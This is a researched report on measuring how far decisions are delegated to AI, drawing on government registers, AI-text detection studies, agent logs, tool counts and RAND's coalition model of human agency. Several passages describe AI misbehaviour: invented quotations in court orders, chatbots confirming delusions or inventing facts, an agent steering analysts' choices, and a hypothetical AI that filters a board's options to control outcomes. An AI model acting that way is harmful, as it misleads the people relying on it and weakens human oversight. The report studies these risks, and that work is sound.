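The inventory classes a use of AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on people's rights or safety, among other things. This is close to the SCHUFA test, which also depends on how much the decision relies on the software. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), from the White House budget office (OMB), requires agencies to report each high-impact use individually.

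Agencies decide which of their own AI uses to label high-impact, though, and the label brings obligations. In April 2026 they had to meet minimum risk-management standards for high-impact uses or stop them. FedScoop reported that around that time several agencies altered their inventories, and some removed the label from certain uses. They may have had good reasons, but the number of uses labeled high-impact can fall without any official relying less on AI.

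The inventory also leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, which are exempt. The Justice Department says its own list is incomplete because the law limits what it can share, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*. That list shows the FBI's uses of AI rising from 19 to 50 in a year. Nine of the 50, including facial recognition, are labelled high-impact. The list doesn't show how many investigations any of the 50 uses affected.

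The Dutch government's algorithm register opened in December 2022 and held about a thousand entries by 2025. Each entry describes what a system is for, its legal basis, the data it uses and how people can intervene. A system gets one entry whether it helps with fifty permits a year or screens a million tax returns.

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard comes closer to counting decisions. Departments use its template to report how often a tool is used, for example as the number of decisions a month, and what role people have in reviewing its output. But they answer in their own words, which makes the records hard to add up, and the template has no field for an override rate. Departments were also slow to comply. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 records in January 2025, almost a year after the government made them compulsory for departments.

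### Estimating AI's share of a body of text

Registers also miss cases where an official pastes a case file into a chatbot without telling anyone. Researchers have therefore looked for traces of AI in published documents. It is hard to tell whether a single document was written by AI, but thousands of documents together can reveal a change in vocabulary.

The most influential method comes from Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, who studied the reviews that scientists write of one another's papers. It works like this:

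1. Take reviews from before ChatGPT and record how often each adjective appears in a sentence. Call this pattern *P*.
2. Give an AI model the instructions that reviewers received, have it write reviews of the same papers, and record its adjectives in the same way. Call this pattern *Q*.
3. Treat the new reviews as a mixture, (1 − *a*) × *P* + *a* × *Q*, where *a* is the share of AI text.
4. Try different values of *a* and keep the one that makes the observed sentences most probable.

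*Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* tests its method on mixtures of human and AI text in known proportions, then estimates that AI wrote or substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews for four AI conferences. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline. The paper found no significant sign of AI in reviews for the *Nature* family of journals.

A single word is enough to illustrate the arithmetic. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, found the word "these" in 50% of the biomedical abstracts published in December 2025. The trend from 2018 to 2022 would have put it at 33%. If *p* is the share of AI-assisted abstracts that contain the word, then

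0.50 = (1 − *a*) × 0.33 + *a* × *p*, so *a* = 0.17 / (*p* − 0.33)

Nobody can observe *p* directly, but it cannot exceed 1, so *a* is at least 0.17/0.67, or 25%. If AI used "these" in 84% of abstracts, *a* would be 33%, and if it did so in 67%, *a* would be 50%.

Holzwarth and colleagues avoid this problem by counting papers that contain at least one word from a long list of words that AI uses unusually often. Almost every AI-assisted paper contains one, so *p* is close to 1 and the lower bound is close to the true share. By this method, 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers showed signs of AI assistance at the end of 2025. A paper counts even if AI only polished one section. For random 255-word passages from methods sections, the figure was 32%.

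### Why the estimates disagree

The mixture method's estimates depend on which AI model supplies *Q* and how it is prompted. Holzwarth and colleagues point to two studies of the same computer science abstracts from early 2024 that produced estimates of 35% and 18%.

Newer models add to the problem because they use words at different rates. Suppose a new model wrote a third of all abstracts, and 67% of its abstracts contained "these". Researchers who still assumed the older model's rate of 84% would estimate AI's share at 22%. If people had only switched from the older model to the new one, the researchers would wrongly conclude that AI use had fallen.

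The formula also treats every text as written either by a person or by AI, but an official may write a paragraph and ask a chatbot to tidy it. With *p* at 84%, the figures for "these" imply that AI wrote a third of the abstracts. But the figures would be the same if people had written every abstract and light AI editing had raised the word's frequency from 33% to 50%.

Human writing also changes as people pick up words from chatbots and some avoid words that might make them look like chatbot users. Vocabulary also differs between groups to begin with. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) therefore compares estimates based on one pooled benchmark with those based on a separate benchmark for each country and field.

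Estimates of how much of a text AI wrote can be far off. *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* (2026) put AI's average share of Japanese research grant abstracts at 18% in 2022, when hardly anyone could have been using AI to write them. The estimate stayed near 18% through 2024 and reached 39% in 2026. The rise of 21 percentage points is better evidence of AI use than the 39% figure, and a second method showed a similar pattern over time.

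### AI text in government documents

Some of the researchers behind the mixture method later applied it outside science. They estimated that by late 2024, AI had written or modified about 18% of the text in complaints to the US consumer finance regulator, up to 24% in corporate press releases and nearly 14% in United Nations press releases. These shares were growing more slowly by then, which could mean that fewer people were taking up AI or that text from newer models was harder to detect.

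More recent studies of governments mostly use detectors, which classify individual texts. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, ran 3,068 US and Chinese documents through Pangram, a commercial detector whose maker partly funded the study. Pangram flagged almost no text from 2021 as AI-written. By early 2026, four of the ten sources showed statistically significant signs of AI writing. The figures below are the average share of a document that the detector flagged.

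| Source | Share flagged, early 2026 |
|---|---|
| China's internet regulator | 13% |
| China's science ministry | 11% |
| *Military Review*, a US Army journal | 10% |
| News from DARPA, the US defence research agency | 8% |
| White House science office news | None |
| AI-related documents in the US Federal Register | None |

Some of these samples are very small. The DARPA figure comes from 13 documents, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 20%. The White House office had published only five documents. The Federal Register, where US agencies publish their rules, supplied 86, but the researchers chose documents about AI, so the sample is weak evidence about rules on other subjects, such as pipelines.

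Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, trained a classifier on older texts and AI-written versions of them. It flagged 2.1% of UK ministerial statements in 2026 and 6.5% of motions in the Swedish parliament's 2025–26 session. A detector that wrongly flagged one human-written text in fifty could produce nearly the whole UK figure. The researchers measured such errors using texts from before ChatGPT, and found that the share of flagged texts had risen steadily in both parliaments since 2022.

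*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) also adjusts for a detector's mistakes and estimates that about one in four web pages contained AI text in August 2026. Government documents seem to contain less, although the studies measure different things.

All of these figures estimate who wrote the text, not who made the decision. A minister can make a decision alone and have a chatbot write the announcement. An official can also follow a chatbot's advice but write the letter by hand, and even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not flag it.

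### A rule in 20 minutes

In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. The report drew on department records and interviews with six staff members. At a demonstration in December 2025, the presenter told more than 100 employees that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing a rule. Staff would do the rest, which one employee took to mean proofreading.

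The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted complete drafts ready for White House review within 30 days, and said getting a draft from Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes. "We want good enough," he said, according to meeting notes. The department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was unpublished at the time.

The 80% to 90% is a share of the writing, not of the decisions. In the demonstration, someone in the audience suggested a topic and Gemini produced something that looked like a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that it lacked the text that would go into the law. Staff delegate little if they first settle what a rule should require and then have Gemini write the background, but they delegate a lot if the proposed requirements come from Gemini and nobody has time to consider others.

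The department's staff may well be short of time, as it had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, since President Trump returned to office. Supporters of the plan argue that rules now take months or years to write and that much of the text is routine. Bridget Dooling, who studies administrative law at Ohio State University, told ProPublica that it made sense to try the tools, but with a lot of scepticism. US law requires agencies to reason their way to a rule, and producing a lot of text does not meet that requirement.

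The White House reviews important proposed rules, the public can usually comment on a proposal, and courts can strike a rule down. These checks would catch some bad drafts, although agencies already use AI to sort the public's comments.

### Two withdrawn court orders

Two US federal judges had to withdraw rulings in July 2025 because AI had introduced errors. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, had refused to dismiss a lawsuit by shareholders of a drug company. A lawyer then pointed out that the opinion contained invented quotations and misreported the outcomes of other cases. Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in schools and universities. His order named parties who were not in the case and quoted words that weren't in the law.

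Senator Chuck Grassley asked both judges for an explanation, and their replies became public in October. An intern in Neals's chambers had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission, and a law clerk in Wingate's chambers had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Both judges said their documents had gone out before the usual checks.

Each judge had full formal authority throughout. The AI tools' influence on the outcomes is harder to determine. Wingate's corrected order still blocked the law, which suggests that the software had produced faulty reasons for a conclusion he would have reached anyway. But courts are supposed to decide based on their reasons, and a judge who hasn't checked them can't be sure that the conclusion follows.

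These cases became known because the drafts contained obvious mistakes and the losing side's lawyers had a motive to look for them. A competent AI draft that a judge signed without reading would probably go unnoticed. The number of withdrawn orders is therefore a poor measure of how many rulings AI has drafted, and it could fall as models improve even if judges rely on them more.

### How often officials disagree with the software

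The most direct evidence would be a record of what the software proposed and what the official then did. The best-known figures come from older systems that produce a score or category instead of a draft.

| System | What it proposes | How often officials depart from it |
|---|---|---|
| Polish job centres, 2014 | Which category of help an unemployed person gets | 0.6% |
| VioGén, used by Spanish police | How much danger a victim of domestic violence is in | About 5% |
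| Child protection hotline, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania | How risky a reported case is | About a third |

The Polish figure comes from official data obtained by the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group. Clerks were allowed to change the category but had little time to consider it, and some feared trouble with their supervisors if they did. Under the SCHUFA test, the software looks very much like the decision-maker.

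The American figure comes from a 2022 study of the hotline by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues. They also found that the staff's disagreements with the scores narrowed the racial gap in investigations. If the county had simply followed the scores, its investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. With the staff's decisions, the gap was 9 points.

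To measure how much control officials keep over decisions drafted by AI, an agency would need to record separately whether the official changed the outcome and whether the official changed the reasons. A word processor can automatically count how much of the text changed, but that count doesn't show whether the decision did. An official can rewrite half of a letter for tone without changing the decision, or reverse the decision by replacing "grant" with "refuse".

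As with the loan officers, an override rate alone can't show how carefully people check the software. Some evidence came from Allegheny County, where a technical fault temporarily made the system display wrong scores for some cases. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova reported in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the software when its score was wrong, even though overriding it sometimes required a supervisor's approval. The staff evidently used information about the cases that the software had missed.

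Agencies could deliberately test whether officials catch errors in AI drafts. Airport security already does something similar by adding fake images of weapons to X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. A benefits office could slip a few deliberately wrong drafts into an official's queue, stop any the official signed before they reached an applicant, and publish the share that were signed.

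## How independently AI agents work: company logs and tool counts

Companies that sell AI agents can see in their logs what a person asked for, what the agent did next and whether the person stepped in. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, analysed such logs in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026.

The analysis draws on Claude Code and Anthropic's API. Claude Code is a programming agent that edits files and runs commands, and Anthropic can follow its sessions from start to finish. The API, through which customers' own software sends requests to Claude, covers thousands of customers and many kinds of work, but there Anthropic could only analyse tool calls in isolation. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running a program or sending a message. The sample contained 998,481 tool calls.

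### How long an agent works alone

A turn in Claude Code begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question, or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled by mid-February and the new users used the agent differently.

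Turn length is a weak proxy for delegation because it also depends on how fast the model works. If a developer gives an agent a job that takes 40 minutes, and the next version is twice as fast, the turn shrinks to 20 minutes even though the developer has delegated the same job.

Anthropic noticed that the longest turns grew smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, and concluded that the models could already handle more independence than people gave them. It cited an estimate by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But an agent might finish such a task much faster than a person, so the gap between five hours and 45 minutes doesn't measure how much independence goes unused. Anthropic also warns that the two figures are not directly comparable. The estimate is also dated. In METR's November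 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

Anthropic's data on its own staff is better evidence. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

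### More automatic approval, more interruptions

By default, Claude Code users must approve each action, but they can choose to approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. The rise in automatic approval therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people stop supervising the agent as they get used to it.

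An agent might plan ten steps, the seventh of which would delete a file the user needs. A new user who reviews each step before it runs refuses the seventh without needing to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent run, watches, and stops it at step seven. Both keep the file, but the first user's log shows approvals and a refusal, while the second's shows an interruption. A third user turns on automatic approval and leaves. That log shows neither approvals nor interruptions, and it would look the same if the user had watched and found nothing wrong. A low interruption rate is therefore as ambiguous as a low override rate.

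The first percentage is also a share of sessions, while the second is a share of turns. A typical session has about four turns, according to Anthropic's June follow-up, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). If each turn had the same independent chance of being interrupted, a rate of 9% of turns would mean at least one interruption in about 31% of sessions, compared with 19% at the newcomers' rate.

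A change in how people supervise is only one possible explanation. Experienced users may attempt harder jobs, which need more correction. They may also be unusually heavy users who delegated more from the start. The comparison covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day.

Anthropic argues that rules should not require a person to approve every action an AI agent takes, because this would slow people down without necessarily making anything safer. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but a loan officer who approves hundreds of offers without reading them illustrates the same problem. The alternative is for people to watch and step in when necessary. This works best where mistakes are easy to spot, as in programming, where people can run code to see whether it works. It is harder in law, where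 checking an opinion may take as much expertise as writing it.

Claude Code also stops on its own to consult the user. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops and sought approval for an action in 11%. These pauses give people a say, but the software determines when they happen. A user who relies on them entirely is close to level 9 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where software determines whether a person hears about a decision.

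### What one provider can't see

For the API, Anthropic had Claude classify each sampled tool call from the surrounding text.

| What the call appeared to have | Share of calls |
|---|---|
| At least one safeguard, such as limited permissions | 80% |
| A human involved in some way | 73% |
| An irreversible effect, such as an email sent to a customer | 0.8% |

The 73% figure probably overstates how much human involvement those texts show. Manual checks showed that Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but sometimes found involvement where there was none. For example, when an agent moderates a person's message, that person isn't directing the agent. But a customer's staff might review the agent's work later, in a system that Anthropic can't see, so the figure could be either too high or too low as a measure of actual human involvement.

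The share also fell as the work got harder, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones. A person can easily approve a one-line edit, but approving every step of a long project soon becomes impractical.

The 0.8% amounts to about 8,000 calls in the sample. It gives every call equal weight, so agents that take many small steps affect it most. If one coding agent edits a file 99 times and another agent sends one email to a customer, only 1% of the calls are irreversible, even though half the agents did something they couldn't undo. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls in the sample. The figure also doesn't show whether a firm still has programmers who could take the work back.

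Claude also scored tool calls from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, meaning how far the agent seemed to operate without explicit instructions. One group of calls, in which agents traded cryptocurrency for profit, averaged 7.7 for autonomy. But some of the logged actions may not have happened. Anthropic can't tell whether anyone executed those trades, and it believes that many apparent data thefts in the sample were tests. The x402 ledger, by contrast, proves that a payment happened but not what part an agent played in it. Matching the two records would help, but Anthropic can't reliably link even its own API requests into complete jobs, and it can't see agents that run on other companies' models.

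### Planning and execution

The June study comes closer to counting delegated decisions. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model identified the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do and what counts as finished) and about 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it, such as which files to change).

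This resembles the split between investment decision and execution in European trade reports, and combining the two into one share causes a similar problem. Suppose Claude makes three of the ten planning decisions in a session and eight of the ten execution decisions. Its share is 55%. If the model that reads the session divides the same execution work into 90 smaller decisions, and Claude still makes 80% of them, its share rises by 20 percentage points to 75%, even though the work hasn't changed.

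People who knew more about the subject delegated more per instruction. A prompt set off about five actions in a typical novice's session and twelve in an expert's. Sessions by users with at least intermediate expertise also reached "verified success" 28–33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices. Verified success requires evidence such as passing tests. In these sessions, more delegation went together with more control, if control means getting the intended result. The evidence comes from transcripts, though, and Anthropic doesn't know whether anybody used the code afterwards.

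The study leaves out non-interactive use, such as a scheduled program that starts Claude every night. Anthropic describes non-interactive use as a substantial share of activity. People presumably make fewer of the decisions in such work, so their share of decisions across all uses of Claude Code is probably lower than these averages.

### Nine-tenths of the code or one-eighth

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has published figures on its own programming that differ even more. By September 2026 AI made 91.3% of the laboratory's code changes, according to Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site. But only 11.9% of merge requests, which are proposals to add a change to the shared code, counted as fully autonomous. For the other 88.1%, people had to set the direction, correct the AI repeatedly or rewrite important parts. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon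 Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, likewise concludes that AI is automating some parts of AI research while humans remain involved.

So the delegated share of the same activity is 91% if it counts all the code AI produces, and 12% if it counts only the work AI can do without close direction. If both figures covered the same set of changes, AI would have produced about 79% of them under human direction and 12% more or less alone, and people would have written the remaining 9%.

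Even the 12% depends on defining "fully autonomous" as fewer than three rounds of human instruction. Under that definition, a merge request counts as autonomous if an engineer writes one page of detailed requirements and gets back working code, but not if an engineer types "carry on" three times, even though the first engineer decided far more of the outcome. Raising the cut-off to five rounds could only increase the share, even if nobody worked differently.

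Other laboratories use different measures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from November, compares the use of agents with the cost of human labour, and tracks lines of code changed and experiments run. None of these measures can be converted into Google's units.

Outside access has not yet solved the problem either. Anthropic let METR examine internal evidence about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold information that could help other AI developers move faster. A treaty that relied on company logs would have to overcome the same objection.

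### Letting a chatbot decide what to say

Agents' logs are mostly about code, but people also delegate personal decisions to chatbots, for instance by asking what to write to a partner and sending the answer unchanged. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful cases in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Most of the team either worked at Anthropic or worked on the argument about gradual disempowerment.

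They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Delegating a task doesn't count as disempowerment by itself. If someone short of time has an AI draft a comment on a plan to clear a forest, they are disempowered only if the comment misstates their view, even if they could have written it themselves. Losing a skill doesn't count either, unless the person needs it to see the world accurately or to act on their values.

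A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured whether a conversation could cause harm. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model graded the potential for harm in the rest from none to severe. They then looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user returning to express regret.

| Type of distortion | How it could arise | Severe potential | Signs that it occurred |
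|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The AI confirms a delusion or invents facts | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgement | The user leaves moral judgements to the AI | 0.01–0.076% | None found |
| Action | The user leaves value-laden decisions or actions to the AI | 0.01–0.076% | 0.018% |

The last two columns don't form a ratio, because the researchers also looked for signs of harm in conversations with moderate potential. 0.018% of the whole sample is about 270 conversations. In some of them, users had sent messages that Claude drafted and later said things like "it wasn't me".

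These rates are low, but Sharma and colleagues think the figures for actual harm are probably underestimates, since many people who regret following advice never tell the chatbot. At 100 million conversations a day, even a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 conversations a day.

The risk was concentrated in personal matters. It was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. A count of tool calls would therefore give most weight to the work in which this study found the least risk. It would miss a person asking a chatbot whether to leave a marriage, because the chatbot can answer without using a tool.

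Moderate or severe potential became more common in conversations with user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear, and the people who give feedback may have changed. Users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average, so satisfaction ratings would be a poor way to detect the problem.

The study examines 1.5 million conversations individually, so it doesn't directly test the gradual disempowerment argument. The researchers suggest that if teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, and the teams' output drifts from what their human members value, important work could drift too. The conversations don't show whether this is happening.

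### Tools that anyone can count

Outsiders can't read the companies' logs, but they can see many of the tools that developers publish for agents. Most of these tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI systems to other software. An MCP server is a small program that offers one or more tools. A calendar server, for example, might offer one tool for reading appointments and another for creating them.

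*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study for the UK government's AI Security Institute, covers 177,436 tools from 19,388 servers published between November 2024 and February 2026. A model sorted them into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something outside the agent. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of use over the period. The institute's blog version, *How are AI Agents used?*, puts the starting share at 24%. The starting share is uncertain because so few people were installing these tools at the time, but the increase is large either way.

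"Use" here means downloads, which count installations, not how often agents call the tools. A company's test system that reinstalls a server every night adds 30 downloads a month even if no agent ever calls its tools, while a server installed once adds one download even if an agent calls its tools a million times. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers, about a fifth, to download figures, and warns that these figures may mostly show what developers are trying out.

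The figures are also per server, not per tool, so the study treats each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If a server has nine tools for changing files and one for reading them, each installation counts as nine uses of action tools, even if the agent only reads files. The 65% is therefore best understood as the share of newly installed tools that would let an agent change something.

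Action tools make up only 36% of published tools. Their share of downloads differs because a few servers attract most of the downloads. Servers from registered companies account for about 5% of the tools but 45 million of the 78 million downloads. Many popular servers let an agent control a web browser or a whole computer. These general-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads. This makes tool counts less informative, because one browser tool can read the news, book a flight or delete an account.

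Payment tools are easier to identify. The UK AI Security Institute reports that the number of servers that can make payments rose from 46 in January 2025 to over 1,200 a year later, and the paper gives 1,578 for February 2026. Developers are rapidly offering more of these tools, but the sums that agents verifiably spend remain tiny.

AI has also made tools easier to publish. The share of new servers that show signs of being built with AI help rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. A rising count may therefore partly reflect easier programming rather than more demand for agents. Stein also points out that counting public tools will stop working if agents start to build their own as they need them.

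### Why 65% and 2.6% can both be right

*Automation's Early Footprint* (2026), by the Canadian AI company Cohere, covers a larger set of 696,291 tools, gathered from seven public directories in May 2026. Only 2.6% of them, about 18,000, could complete a recorded work task from start to finish, which seems at first to conflict with the evidence that agents are increasingly taking actions.

The recorded tasks come from O*NET, a US government database that describes what people in each occupation do. A language model checked whether each tool could carry out its closest task by itself. Tools failed if they only inform a worker or handle one step of a process that a person still coordinates.

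Part of the gap between 65% and 2.6% comes from comparing downloads with published tools, since Stein's figure for published tools is 36%. Most of the rest arises because Stein counts tools that change something, while Cohere counts only tools that can finish a task. A tool that sends an email is an action tool, because the email leaves the agent's system and reaches someone. But if the recorded task is to arrange meetings, sending the invitation is only one step, so the tool fails Cohere's test.

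An agent could still arrange the meeting by using one tool to read the calendars, another to book a room and a third to send the invitation. None of these tools passes the test alone, so 2.6% isn't a limit on how much work agents can do. In most of the categories Cohere found among the unmatched tools, the tools perform parts of familiar tasks.

Cohere calls the 2.6% a floor because its count leaves out the many tools that companies keep private. Including them would increase the total as well as the number of matching tools, so the share would rise only if private tools completed whole tasks more often than public ones. Cohere considers this plausible because many private tools probably handle routine office processes.

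The supply of tools is also uneven. Of the 923 occupations in the database, 419 had no matching activity, while more than a thousand tools matched a single graphic design task, using software to generate new images. That count doesn't show how much designers delegate, since they may use only a few of the tools or none.

The counts follow a tool through different stages, and a payment tool illustrates what each can show.

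| What is counted | What it shows about a payment tool | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Tools published | A developer thought it worth building | Whether anyone wants it |
| Downloads | A person or program installed it | Whether an agent ever used it |
| Tool calls | An agent tried to pay | Whether a person had settled the details, unless the log includes the instructions |
| Completed payments | Money moved | Whether an agent or a simple script was responsible |

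Stein could check downloads against actual use only with data from Smithery, a directory of MCP servers that publishes usage figures for the servers it makes available. Between January and August 2025, software and IT tools made up 80% of uses there, against 90% of downloads elsewhere. Downloads therefore overrepresent programmers, but both sources suggest that most activity was in software.

The institute built its tool monitor with the Bank of England, partly to spot new kinds of agent payments early. Stein suggests that authorities could next track agents' actions as a share of all transactions. Tool counts can't show this share because they don't include total transactions. Calculating it would require records from banks and AI companies, because no public directory contains them.

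## RAND's formal model of who can decide

The counts from trade reports, staff surveys, payment ledgers and agents' logs are each specific to one field. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026), RAND mathematician Alvin Moon and RAND policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux propose metrics that should work in any field. They ask which groups of people and AI systems have the power to settle a decision, rather than counting the decisions software makes.

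They want to track "collective human agency", which The Washington Stand's opinion article *When the Machine Decides* (2026) paraphrases as humanity's capacity to make important choices about shared resources, institutions and the social environment. This is a property of groups, so individuals could become more capable with AI while their groups become less able to make such choices. Boudreaux describes his own gain in capability in the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), where he says he can now write apps and build simulations that he never expected to manage.

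The model uses social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual votes or preferences into a decision. In that theory, a voting rule is a table that gives the group's decision for every possible combination of votes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains, two procedures that always turn the same votes into the same decisions count as one rule. This makes the theory very general, but the table doesn't show why members voted as they did.

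### Decisive and minimal coalitions

A coalition is decisive if its members can settle the outcome by agreeing, whatever everyone else wants. On a hypothetical five-seat company board that decides by majority, any three members who agree are decisive, and so are any four or all five, which makes 10 + 5 + 1 = 16 decisive coalitions. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive after losing any one member. The ten groups of three are minimal, but the larger groups aren't, because they would still have a majority without one of their members.

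The minimal coalitions determine the whole rule, because a group is decisive exactly when it contains one of them. According to a formula in *Power Indices and minimal winning Coalitions* (2008), a board of five could use any of 7,579 rules, including majority voting and rules that give the chair a veto or extra votes.

Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics:

- the distribution of decisive coalitions, or how widely the members share the power to decide;
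- the size of minimal coalitions, or how few members need to agree;
- the composition of minimal coalitions, or who those members are.

### The third AI seat

Suppose the hypothetical company replaces its human directors, one at a time, with AI systems that vote.

| AI seats | Human share of seats | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 80% | 4 | 6 | 0 |
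| 2 | 60% | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 40% | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 20% | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 10 |

When AIs hold two of the five seats, the three humans can pass anything they agree on, while the AIs need at least one human vote to pass anything. If an AI replaces one of those humans, the positions reverse. The human share of seats falls by 20 percentage points with every such replacement, so a chart of that share would not show that this one moved the power to decide alone from the humans to the AIs.

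The change appears only in the composition of the coalitions. In every row the board has 16 decisive coalitions and its minimal coalitions have three members, and both numbers would stay the same even if AIs took every seat. Averaging the composition would also hide the change. With two AI seats, humans fill 18 of the 30 places in the ten minimal coalitions, or 60%, which is the same as their share of the board. An analyst would have to check whether any minimal coalition is all human or all AI.

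The table also treats each AI as a separate voter. If two AI seats ran copies of the same model and always voted alike, they would need only one of the three humans to vote with them to win. Theorists of voting power, a field that *Power Indices and minimal winning Coalitions* traces back to 1946, measure this advantage by counting how often a change in one voter's vote would change the result. The three humans can vote in eight different ways, and the AI pair's vote settles the outcome in six of them. Each human's vote settles it in only two of the eight combinations of the others' votes, so the pair decides the outcome three times as often as a human does, with only twice as many votes.

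### Automated out, outvoted or steered

Moon and Boudreaux describe three pathways by which AI reduces human agency. One is human disenfranchisement, in which fewer humans take part in decisions. If the company dropped two of its five human directors and gave their work to software that has no vote, a decision would need two people instead of three. The minimal coalitions would still be entirely human, so the change would appear in the size metric but not in the human share.

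In AI enfranchisement, AI systems join the group that decides, as in the table. Boudreaux says they "effectively" become members, which suggests that they don't need an official vote. Including members without a vote helps the model reflect who really has authority, but somebody then has to judge when an adviser has become a member. The EU's highest court left a similar question open when it ruled on SCHUFA's credit scores.

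Under AI agenda control, humans hold all the votes, but an AI shapes the options they vote on. Suppose the board again has five human directors and must decide what to do with a surplus.

| Directors | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Expand | Repay debt | Raise pay |
| Two | Repay debt | Raise pay | Expand |
| One | Raise pay | Expand | Repay debt |

Expansion beats repayment by 3 votes to 2, repayment beats higher pay by 4 to 1, and higher pay beats expansion by 3 to 2. The French thinker Nicolas de Condorcet described such circular majorities in 1785. If software prepares the board's papers and presents only two of the options, it can make any option win by leaving out the one that would beat it. Each director would still vote the same way on any given pair. The board still has ten minimal coalitions of three humans, so none of the three metrics changes.

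The trick also works without circular preferences, because the software could leave out an option that would beat both of the others. A director who knew about that option could bring it up, but Boudreaux worries that people wouldn't know the missing options had existed.

An analyst could capture agenda control in the metrics by counting the software as a member of the board. If no option reaches the board without the software's approval, adopting one takes the software and three directors. The board would then have ten minimal coalitions of four, all including the software, which amounts to a veto. But the analyst would first have to discover that the software was filtering the options, and the meeting minutes might not show this.

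*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, an experiment by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, suggests how much an AI adviser can influence a decision without having a vote. Fifty specialists in causal analysis studied a dataset with an AI coding agent and recommended whether to roll out a policy or discontinue it. For four decisions during the analysis and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for that option.

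On the four analytical decisions, participants followed the agent 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The agent's lean on the final recommendation had no statistically significant effect. But in an exploratory analysis, its leans on the earlier decisions alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. When asked to justify their choices, only 15% of participants mentioned the agent.

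A coalition analysis based on formal authority would list each specialist as the only decision-maker. But this case shows that influence over the early steps can matter more than influence over the last step, which is usually the one institutions record. The case isn't quite agenda control, because the agent didn't hide any options. People might also defer less on questions that have a clearly right answer.

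### What the terminal state means

Different groups normally settle different matters. A board sets a company's budget, a court decides its lawsuits and voters choose the government that taxes it. Moon and Boudreaux's model has a terminal state in which one minimal coalition is decisive for all choices.

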